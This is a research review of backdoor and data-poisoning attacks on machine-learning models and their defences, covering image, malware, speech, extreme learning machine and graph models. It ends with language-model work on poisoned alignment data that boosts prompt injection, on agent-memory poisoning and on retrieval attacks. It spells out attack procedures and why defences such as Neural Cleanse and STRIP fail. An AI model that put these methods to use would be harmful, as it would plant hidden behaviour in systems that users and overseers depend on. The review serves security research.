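| Defence | Assumption | Result against rotation |
|---|---|---|
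| Neural Cleanse | A small patch can imitate the trigger | Found nothing in any of four models |
| STRIP | The trigger still works under an overlaid image | Caught at most 10.5% of triggered images while rejecting 10% of clean ones |
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned images are outliers inside the network | Removed about 75% of poisoned signs, but only 4% or 40% of poisoned faces |
| Activation Clustering | Poisoned images form a separate cluster inside the network | Removed 40% to 80% of poisoned images on average |

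Rotation changes the whole image, so no small patch resembles it. STRIP probably fails because laying an upright image over a tilted one obscures the tilt. The last two defences sometimes worked well, but not reliably. In one traffic-sign setting, Activation Clustering removed over 98% of the poisoned images in four runs and none in the fifth, and it also discarded nearly 40% of the clean signs. The abstract of the workshop version, in ACM's *AISec'22* (2022), also reports that none of the five defences it covers works consistently.

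### Latent triggers in malware detectors

Malware changes over time, so antivirus companies keep retraining their detectors, partly on files from sharing services such as VirusTotal. An attacker can submit harmless programs that contain a trigger. The company labels these programs correctly, which makes this a clean-label attack. The retrained detector may learn to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless, and then miss malware that contains it.

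*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, by Severi, Meyer and colleagues, had already studied clean-label attacks on classifiers that use features chosen by people. At AISec 2023, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues presented *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, which studied attacks on MalConv and AvastNet, two networks that learn their own features from a file's raw bytes. They trained both networks on 500,000 files, half of them malicious, and then poisoned a later update of about 64,000 files. They measured success as the share of 4,000 malware samples containing the trigger that the updated detector missed.

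Their first trigger was a fixed sequence of bytes, the software equivalent of the yellow square. MalConv runs many small pattern detectors over a file and keeps only the strongest response of each. D'Onghia and colleagues suspect that this step discards the weak responses that a fixed byte sequence produces. Their second trigger was a latent trigger, which exists only in the network's internal features as a particular combination of unusually strong responses. Many different byte sequences can produce that combination, so two triggered files need not share any sequence that a scanner could search for.

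| Trigger | Labels | Detector | What the attacker knows | Poisoning rate | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Dirty | MalConv | Everything | 30% | 91% |
| Fixed | Dirty | AvastNet | Everything | 30% | 90% |
| Fixed | Clean | AvastNet | Architecture | 5% | 39% |
| Fixed | Clean | MalConv | Architecture | 30% | 8.5% |
| Latent | Clean | MalConv | Architecture and weights | 0.1% | 100% |
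| Latent | Clean | MalConv | Architecture and 20% of the training data | 3% | 38% |
| Latent | Clean | MalConv | Architecture only | 9% | 32% |

The fixed trigger worked well only for an insider who could change labels, and even then clean accuracy fell by 4.4 points for AvastNet and 7.4 for MalConv. In the clean-label setting, it failed against MalConv, which misses about 4% of malware even after an unpoisoned update. Its result against AvastNet was 39%, but every higher poisoning rate, including those above 30%, gave a lower result, so the effect was erratic.

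The latent trigger achieves its perfect score only if the attacker has the detector's exact weights, which might come from a leak or from reverse-engineering the antivirus product. Without them, the attacker has to compute the trigger on a substitute model, and the detector still catches about two thirds of the malware. That might still be enough for a criminal who sends out thousands of files. In the abstract, 0.1% means 32 poisoned samples among 32,000. The full update contained about 32,000 malicious and 32,000 harmless files, so the percentage apparently refers to one half of it.

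D'Onghia and colleagues tried two detection methods, STRIP and MNTD, on the latent backdoor. For STRIP, they mixed each program with pieces of clean ones. Triggered files behaved somewhat differently from clean files, but not clearly enough to separate them. Mixing probably destroys the trigger, since producing it takes extensive changes to the file. MNTD trains a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. They trained 400 small models as examples for the classifier, but it did hardly better than guessing. They attribute this to the examples, which contained only fixed triggers.

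Retraining on a small clean dataset removed the fixed-trigger backdoors. The paper reports no such test for the latent backdoor, an unfortunate gap because a detector that gets regular updates will go through more training anyway. The attack puts its bytes in parts of the file that hold no program code, so a company could blank out those parts before scanning. This would probably stop the attack, but malware often hides its real code in unusual places, and blanking them out would also remove that evidence.

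Attackers have other targets in the updating process. Companies can use drift detectors to notice when new malware no longer resembles the training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) investigate how evasion and poisoning affect these detectors, both alone and together with the classifier.

### Forcing a model to abstain

An attacker may only need to stop a model from answering, not make it answer wrongly. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, describes a backdoor that does this. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2021 and at AISec in 2023.

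Their target is a model with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that small changes to an input can't change the model's answer. For an image *x* and a model *f*, the guarantee is

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε at any pixel

where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Nobody can test all these images one by one, so the certifier computes a range for each class's score. Suppose "stop" scores between 4.0 and 6.0 under all the permitted changes, and no other class can score above 3.1. "Stop" always wins, and the certifier approves the answer. If "yield" could reach 4.5, the ranges overlap and the system abstains, even though the answer might never change in reality.

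Abstaining is safer than guessing, but something else then has to do the work. A self-driving car might hand control to the driver, and an app store might send the program to a human reviewer. If *a* is the share of inputs on which the system abstains, then

average cost per input = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

The fallback can easily cost a thousand times more than the model. An app store might get 10,000 updates a day, with a model that abstains on 2% of them and enough staff to review 300. If an attacker slips a trigger that makes the model abstain into a code library used by 1,000 of the updates, the reviewers would face about 1,180 cases a day, and honest developers would wait in the same queue.

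To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them random labels. The network can't learn a consistent answer for the trigger, so its scores for triggered images stay close together and the ranges overlap. Lorenz and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on the German traffic signs. The trigger was a white 4 × 4 pixel square, and the number of poisoned images equalled 1% of the clean data. Each cell below gives the poisoned model's abstention rate, in per cent, on clean images and then on triggered ones. Adversarial training includes images altered to fool the model, and provable training directly optimises the ranges that the certifier computes.

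| Dataset and ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Provable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.02 | 13 / 84 | 9 / 84 | 3 / 66 |
| Digits, 0.03 | 53 / 99 | 34 / 97 | 4 / 54 |
| Digits, 0.05 | 99 / 100 | 93 / 100 | 5 / 6 |
| Traffic signs, 0.005 | 62 / 87 | 44 / 83 | 18 / 59 |

According to the abstract in ACM's 2023 proceedings, 1% poisoned data can make the model unavailable for up to 100% of triggered inputs. In the preprint's results, unavailability reaches 100% only where the model also abstains on most clean images, so it is useless even without the trigger. The first row is better evidence for the attack, because a model that abstains on 9% of clean digits and 84% of triggered ones would pass inspection and then fail in use.

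An attacker who controls the training can do much better. In one such test with ε at 0.05, the model abstained on 6% of clean digits and on every triggered one. It still classified nearly 99% of the triggered digits correctly, so someone who checked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong, even if they knew the trigger.

The provably trained models got only 9% of triggered digits right on average, yet the certifier abstained on only 6% of them at ε = 0.05. Most of the answers it certified were therefore wrong, which is arguably worse than abstaining. The low abstention rate doesn't show that provable training resisted the poisoning, because a certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

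The digit results come from a certifier called auto_LiRPA, and a second one, DeepPoly, gave nearly identical figures at ε = 0.02. All the networks were small, because certifiers of this kind work poorly on large ones. The effect was much weaker on a somewhat deeper traffic-sign network, where the share of approved answers at ε = 0.003 fell from 50% on clean images to 32% on triggered ones.

Three defences failed on the digit models. Neural Cleanse found nothing, because this backdoor has no target class. Trojan network detection, which looks for inputs that strongly excite a suspect model, failed because the trigger affected all the class scores about equally. Fine-pruning helped a little. After it removed 75% of the neurons in one layer, the certifier approved 38% of answers on triggered digits, up from 16%, compared with 91% on clean digits.

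Lorenz and colleagues ended by calling for guarantees that also cover attacks on the training data. In 2024, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz published *FullCert*, which they describe as the first certifier to give deterministic guarantees against manipulation of both the training data and the inputs.

### Poisoning rate or number of examples

All three papers measure the attacker's effort mainly by the poisoning rate, which now looks like the wrong measure for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant. The same number of documents makes up a share about 43 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest,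 so a developer can't count on diluting the poison with more clean text. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

The AISec papers can't settle the question for images or malware. They vary the amount of poison while the clean dataset stays the same size, so the rate and the number of poisoned samples rise together. But the number needed depends on what the backdoor has to do. In the same traffic-sign dataset, four rotated images gave 69% success at 45° when the model had to misread only stop signs, while about 400 gave 81% across signs of every class.

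A poisoning rate also may not show how much work an attack takes. D'Onghia and colleagues describe the two weaker latent attacks as 3% and 9% poisoning, and elsewhere as 15,000 and 45,000 files. Those counts are 3% and 9% of the original 500,000 training files. In the much smaller update, the same percentages would be roughly 2,000 and 6,000 files. An attacker could submit 32 files to a sharing service in an afternoon, but submitting thousands might attract attention.

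## Speech, graphs, robust training and language models: the papers of 2024 to 2026

Two of the four backdoor papers at AISec 2024 attack kinds of model that researchers had rarely tested for backdoors. The other two study what happens to a backdoor when the defender changes the training method. Later papers at the workshop have shifted to language models, where attackers can often achieve an effect similar to a backdoor's without changing the weights.

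### A tone of voice as the trigger

*EmoBack* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) uses the emotion in a speaker's voice as the trigger for a backdoor in speaker identification, where a network decides which of a fixed set of people is talking. In the paper's scenario, police use such a system to find suspects in voice calls, and a suspect who speaks with the trigger emotion is identified as an innocent person.

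As with the rotated stop signs, the attacker doesn't have to edit the recordings. The attacker picks a target speaker and an emotion, such as sadness, and then changes the dataset:

1. Remove any recordings in which the target speaker already sounds sad.
2. Delete other people's sad recordings until the remaining ones make up the intended poisoning rate, either 5% or 10%.
3. Relabel the remaining sad recordings as the target speaker.

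The researchers tested three networks on recordings of ten English speakers, ten Chinese speakers and 24 actors. The attack's success rate against ECAPA-TDNN, one of the more complex networks, was 82% to 95% on the English recordings and 86% to 99% on the Chinese ones, depending on the emotion and the target speaker's gender. Its success rate against the simpler X-vectors network was 52% to 76% on the English recordings. The attack was much less successful on the actors, perhaps because that dataset has only 1,440 recordings. Clean accuracy was at least 86.4% throughout. Cutting the poisoning rate to 5% generally weakened the attack, in one case reducing its success rate to 45%.

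The best result, 98.9%, used neutral speech as the trigger, which is impractical. People speak neutrally most of the time, so the police system would identify most callers as the same person and somebody would soon notice. The clean accuracy figure doesn't reveal this problem, because the procedure apparently leaves no correctly labelled recordings in the trigger emotion to test on. Sadness is more practical and still reached 94% to 95% on English speech with the two more complex networks, but any sad caller would set off the backdoor by accident, and sad callers are much more common than stop signs tilted by 45 degrees.

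Step 2 also helps the attacker a lot. Someone who can only contribute mislabelled recordings can't delete the correctly labelled sad ones, which would teach the network to identify sad speakers correctly.

The defences did badly, except for pruning, which partly worked. Schoof and colleagues tested only the pruning step of fine-pruning. Removing a small share of neurons from many layers cut attack success by around 40% in the best case, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but pruning worked less well against the neutral trigger. STRIP-ViTA, a version of STRIP that also handles audio, couldn't separate triggered recordings from clean ones at any usable error rate, probably because a sad voice mixed with other voices no longer sounds sad. Reducing the audio quality lowered clean accuracy at least as much as attack success. In some tests, resampling the audio at a lower rate made the sad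 trigger more effective.

The researchers had relied on real recordings because they weren't sure that artificially altered emotional speech would sound right. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) instead uses text-to-speech software to generate the poisoned speech for an attack on a model that recognises emotions.

### A backdoor in a single calculation

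An extreme learning machine is a small neural network whose hidden layer has fixed random weights and whose output weights are found in a single calculation. This makes it fast enough for cheap devices and some medical uses. In *ELMs Under Siege*, Tajalli, Koffas and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a network, even though it doesn't go through the usual gradual training.

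Let each row of a matrix H hold the hidden layer's outputs for one training example, and let the same row of T hold the correct answer. The output weights β should satisfy Hβ = T as nearly as possible, and the solution is

β = H†T

where H† is the Moore-Penrose inverse, which gives the β with the smallest total squared error. If the attacker has poisoned some examples, they are simply extra rows in H and T, so the same calculation minimises

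Σ |hβ − t|² over clean examples + Σ |h′β − t\*|² over poisoned examples

Here h and h′ are the hidden outputs for a clean and a triggered example, t is a correct label and t\* is the target class. If the trigger shifts the hidden outputs by roughly d, the scores for a triggered image are (h + d)β, which is the ordinary score hβ plus a contribution dβ from the trigger. The calculation can fit both sums well with a β that leaves hβ unchanged and makes dβ add a lot to the target class's score. If a handwritten 4 scores 0.9 for "4" and 0.1 for "0", and the trigger adds 1.0 to the score for "0", the machine classifies the digit as a 0.

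This also suggests that a larger hidden layer helps the attacker because it gives β more freedom to respond to the trigger without disturbing the clean scores. In the experiments, attack success rose with the size of the hidden layer, most clearly for the smallest trigger, a 2 × 2 pixel square. The owner gained much less, since going from 5,000 to 8,000 hidden neurons raised the simple machine's accuracy on handwritten digits only from 96.6% to 97.0%.

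Tajalli and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 0.2% to 5% on images of digits and clothing, brain scans and a table of breast tumour measurements. Attack success reached 100% in some settings, usually with little loss of clean accuracy. On the brain scans, the simple machine reached at most 90.3%. A version with three hidden layers resisted small triggers and low poisoning rates better, but it takes longer to train, and fast training is the main reason for using such a machine.

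The attack success rates on the two medical datasets may be inflated, because the formula doesn't exclude test examples that already belong to the target class. With only two classes, including them would give even a clean model a substantial "success" rate.

The second attack poisons the supposedly random weights. The attacker builds an ordinary network of the same shape, freezes its output layer and trains its hidden layer on poisoned data. The attacker then passes off the hidden weights as random, and the victim calculates the output weights from clean data. The attack still succeeded close to 100% of the time in most of the digit and clothing tests. The hidden layer has presumably learned to make a triggered image look like one from the target class, so output weights calculated from clean data give it the target label.

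The researchers call this attack less realistic because honest users would have to accept someone else's numbers instead of generating their own. But it clearly illustrates the same transfer-learning risk as the Swedish road signs.

Pruning generally failed. This isn't surprising for the first attack, because the hidden neurons are random, so none has learned the trigger, and the backdoor is in the output weights. Pruning and then recalculating those weights from clean data removed the backdoor in most cases and restored accuracy. Tajalli and colleagues rightly dismiss this as a defence, because the machine trains in one step and a user with enough clean data could just generate a new hidden layer and start again.

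### Shrinking a graph before training

A graph neural network works on data made of nodes and the edges between them, such as papers and their citations. Each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours. To plant a backdoor, the attacker attaches a trigger, which is a small group of extra nodes, to some existing nodes and relabels those existing nodes as the target class.

Large graphs need a lot of memory, so engineers often shrink them before training. *On the Robustness of Graph Reduction Against GNN Backdoor* (Zhu, Mandulak and colleagues, 2024) examines whether shrinking a graph also affects backdoors. It compares six methods of coarsening, which merges groups of nodes into "super-nodes", with six methods of sparsification, which deletes edges. A super-node blends its members' features and takes their most common label. If four clean biology papers are merged with a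 poisoned one labelled "physics", the super-node is labelled "biology" and the false label disappears.

The main tests used one method of each kind and attached three-node triggers to 5% of the graph's nodes. The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, of two existing attacks, UGBA and GTA, over three network designs.

| Attack and dataset | Full graph | 70% of nodes left | 30% of nodes left | 70% of edges left | 30% of edges left |
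|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA, Cora | 93 | 68 | 36 | 91 | 75 |
| UGBA, PubMed | 83 | 66 | 57 | 77 | 58 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 73 | 50 | 28 | 90 | 48 |
| GTA, PubMed | 86 | 48 | 44 | 92 | 98 |

Coarsening lowered attack success in every row of the table, while sparsification sometimes raised it. On Cora, deleting only a tenth of the edges raised GTA's success rate from 85% to 99.9%. However, some baselines differ between the paper's two sets of results: GTA's success rate on the full Cora graph is 85% in the sparsification results but 67% in the coarsening results. Comparisons between the two methods are therefore safest where the baselines match, as they do in the table.

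The protection can reduce accuracy. Under UGBA, merging Cora down to 30% of its nodes lowered clean accuracy from 85% to 75%, a loss few users would accept. On PubMed, accuracy fell by only about one point. On OGB-arxiv, the largest graph, it fell by about three points with 30% of the nodes left and nine with 30% of the edges left.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect of coarsening mainly to the merging of trigger nodes. With 70% of PubMed's nodes left, 84% of the UGBA triggers had at least some of their nodes merged, while only 2% of the false labels had reverted. Merging can't be the whole explanation, because on OGB-arxiv at the same setting only 2.5% of triggers had merged, yet attack success fell by 23 points.

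Sparsification leaves false labels and features unchanged. It disconnects some triggers, but it also removes clean neighbours, so a trigger that stays attached may have more influence over its node. Results also varied by method, and one called Forest Fire increased attack success by more than 15% in one setting on the DBLP dataset.

The averages also combine very different results for different network designs. With 70% of PubMed's nodes left, UGBA's success rate fell from 81% to 49% on GraphSAGE and from 82% to 68% on GAT. On GCN it fell only from 86% to 81%, so somebody using GCN would get little benefit.

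The attackers in these tests also didn't know that the defender would shrink the graph. An adaptive attacker could try triggers that survive merging, and Zhu and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work. The protection from coarsening is a useful side benefit for people who already need to save memory, but it doesn't stop the attack, which still works half the time.

### Two kinds of robust training

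Anti-backdoor learning, which Yige Li and co-authors introduced in 2021, tries to train a clean model on poisoned data. Networks often learn a trigger faster than the real task, so the method treats examples that the network fits unusually well early in training as suspicious. It sets them aside and later trains the network to unlearn them. Related defences also split the data into a clean pool and a polluted one and treat the two differently, according to *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*.

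A clean split is hard to achieve when the trigger is subtle. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) show that it may not be necessary if the defender also uses adversarial training, the standard protection against adversarial examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

Σ max loss(f(x′), y), where x′ differs from x by at most ε at any pixel

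For each image, the inner step finds the small change that most increases the model's error, and the outer step trains the model to classify the altered image correctly.

Adversarial training alone can make backdoors more successful, according to earlier work cited by Zhao and Wressnegger. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε, the largest permitted change to a pixel, is 8. A faint pattern that shifts each pixel by 5 can vanish under the permitted changes, so the network can't rely on it. But a bright yellow square differs from its background by perhaps 150, which no permitted change can hide, so it is an unusually reliable clue to the label.

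Their own tests, on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, fit this explanation. Adversarial training with ε at 8 suppressed two backdoors whose triggers cover the whole image, Blend and WaNet, but failed to stop two that use a patch, BadNets and Trojan. Patches have a corresponding weakness, though. Once an ordinary model has learned a patch backdoor, a small change to a poisoned image can hardly ever shift the model's answer, whereas most clean images are easy to disturb. The defence, A-ABL, uses this difference:

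1. Train an ordinary model on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every training image, search for a small change that makes this model change its answer. Throw out the images for which the search fails.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the rest, using adversarial training with at least as large a permitted change as in step 2.

The second step catches patches and the third handles subtler triggers. The filter also discards some clean images, but this is harmless if enough remain. A few missed patches may not matter, since adversarial training works better when the poisoning rate is low. Unlike Yoshida and Fujino's method, A-ABL needs no extra clean images.

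Zhao and Wressnegger evaluated A-ABL against seven attacks, using three network designs and three datasets. They report that it reduced attack success more than other anti-backdoor learning methods did, with accuracy comparable to adversarial training alone. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, so matching it is a weak result for users who don't need protection from adversarial examples. For users who do, the extra computation is mostly one more round of ordinary training and the search in step 2.

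An adaptive attacker would look for a trigger fragile enough to pass the filter but strong enough to survive adversarial training. The larger permitted change in step 3 makes such a trigger harder to find. One could still exist, because the filter measures fragility in the first model, while the backdoor has to form in the second.

The same researchers have since continued to work on selecting training data. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (ICML 2026) selects a subset of the training data by adding up the model's uncertainty over many rounds of training instead of using a single round.

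### Language models and agents

*Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (2025) studies backdoors in a system made of an audio encoder, a language model and a connector between them. Developers often take these parts from different sources, and a backdoor in one can spread to the whole system. The study attacks each part separately to find out how this happens.

The closest recent paper at AISec is *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, by Shao, Liu and colleagues, which the workshop lists among its 2025 papers. Alignment here means the later training that teaches a model to follow its user's instructions and refuse harmful ones. The attack poisons the data for this training so that the model more readily follows injected commands, such as one hidden in a web page that a user wants summarised.

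This is much like a backdoor, since the attacker changes the training data, the weakness ends up in the weights, and a user who never gives the model hostile text has little reason to notice it. But a backdoor normally ties one secret trigger to one behaviour chosen at training time, whereas someone who injects a prompt writes the command later and can ask for something different each time. Other attackers could also exploit the same weakness.

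Prompt injection already works on many unpoisoned language models, whereas a yellow square has no effect on an unpoisoned sign classifier. A fair measure of this kind of poisoning is therefore how much it increases successful injections compared with an unpoisoned model. Detectors such as Neural Cleanse may have no fixed trigger to reconstruct.

*Trojan Hippo Bench*, the agent-memory benchmark that Das, Piet and colleagues presented at AISec in 2026, is further from a backdoor in the usual sense. An agent's memory is usually a collection of notes that software stores outside the model and adds to its input in later sessions. An attacker can plant a malicious note there without changing the model's weights. The note can lie dormant until a relevant request arrives, which may explain the name "trojan". But the owner can read the notes and delete a bad one, whereas removing a trained-in backdoor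 requires repairing or replacing the model.

Other work at the workshop concerns text that a model reads while in use. According to AISec, Alina Oprea's 2024 keynote covered a poisoning attack on models that look up documents before answering. A 2025 paper, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, presents an attack on the software that loads such documents. The backdoor defences in the earlier AISec papers would be of little use against these attacks, because they check the weights for hidden behaviour or the training set for poison, and both can be clean.

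In one of the 2026 keynotes, Boris Köpf of Microsoft proposed labelling the data an agent handles by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, then enforcing fixed rules about where the data may go and what it may influence. An agent might be allowed to summarise an unknown web page, for instance, but not to send an email because of something written there. This defence doesn't depend on finding the attack. The rules are enforced outside the model, so they should also limit the damage if untrusted text triggers a real backdoor. They would do less against a backdoor whose trigger comes from a trusted source.
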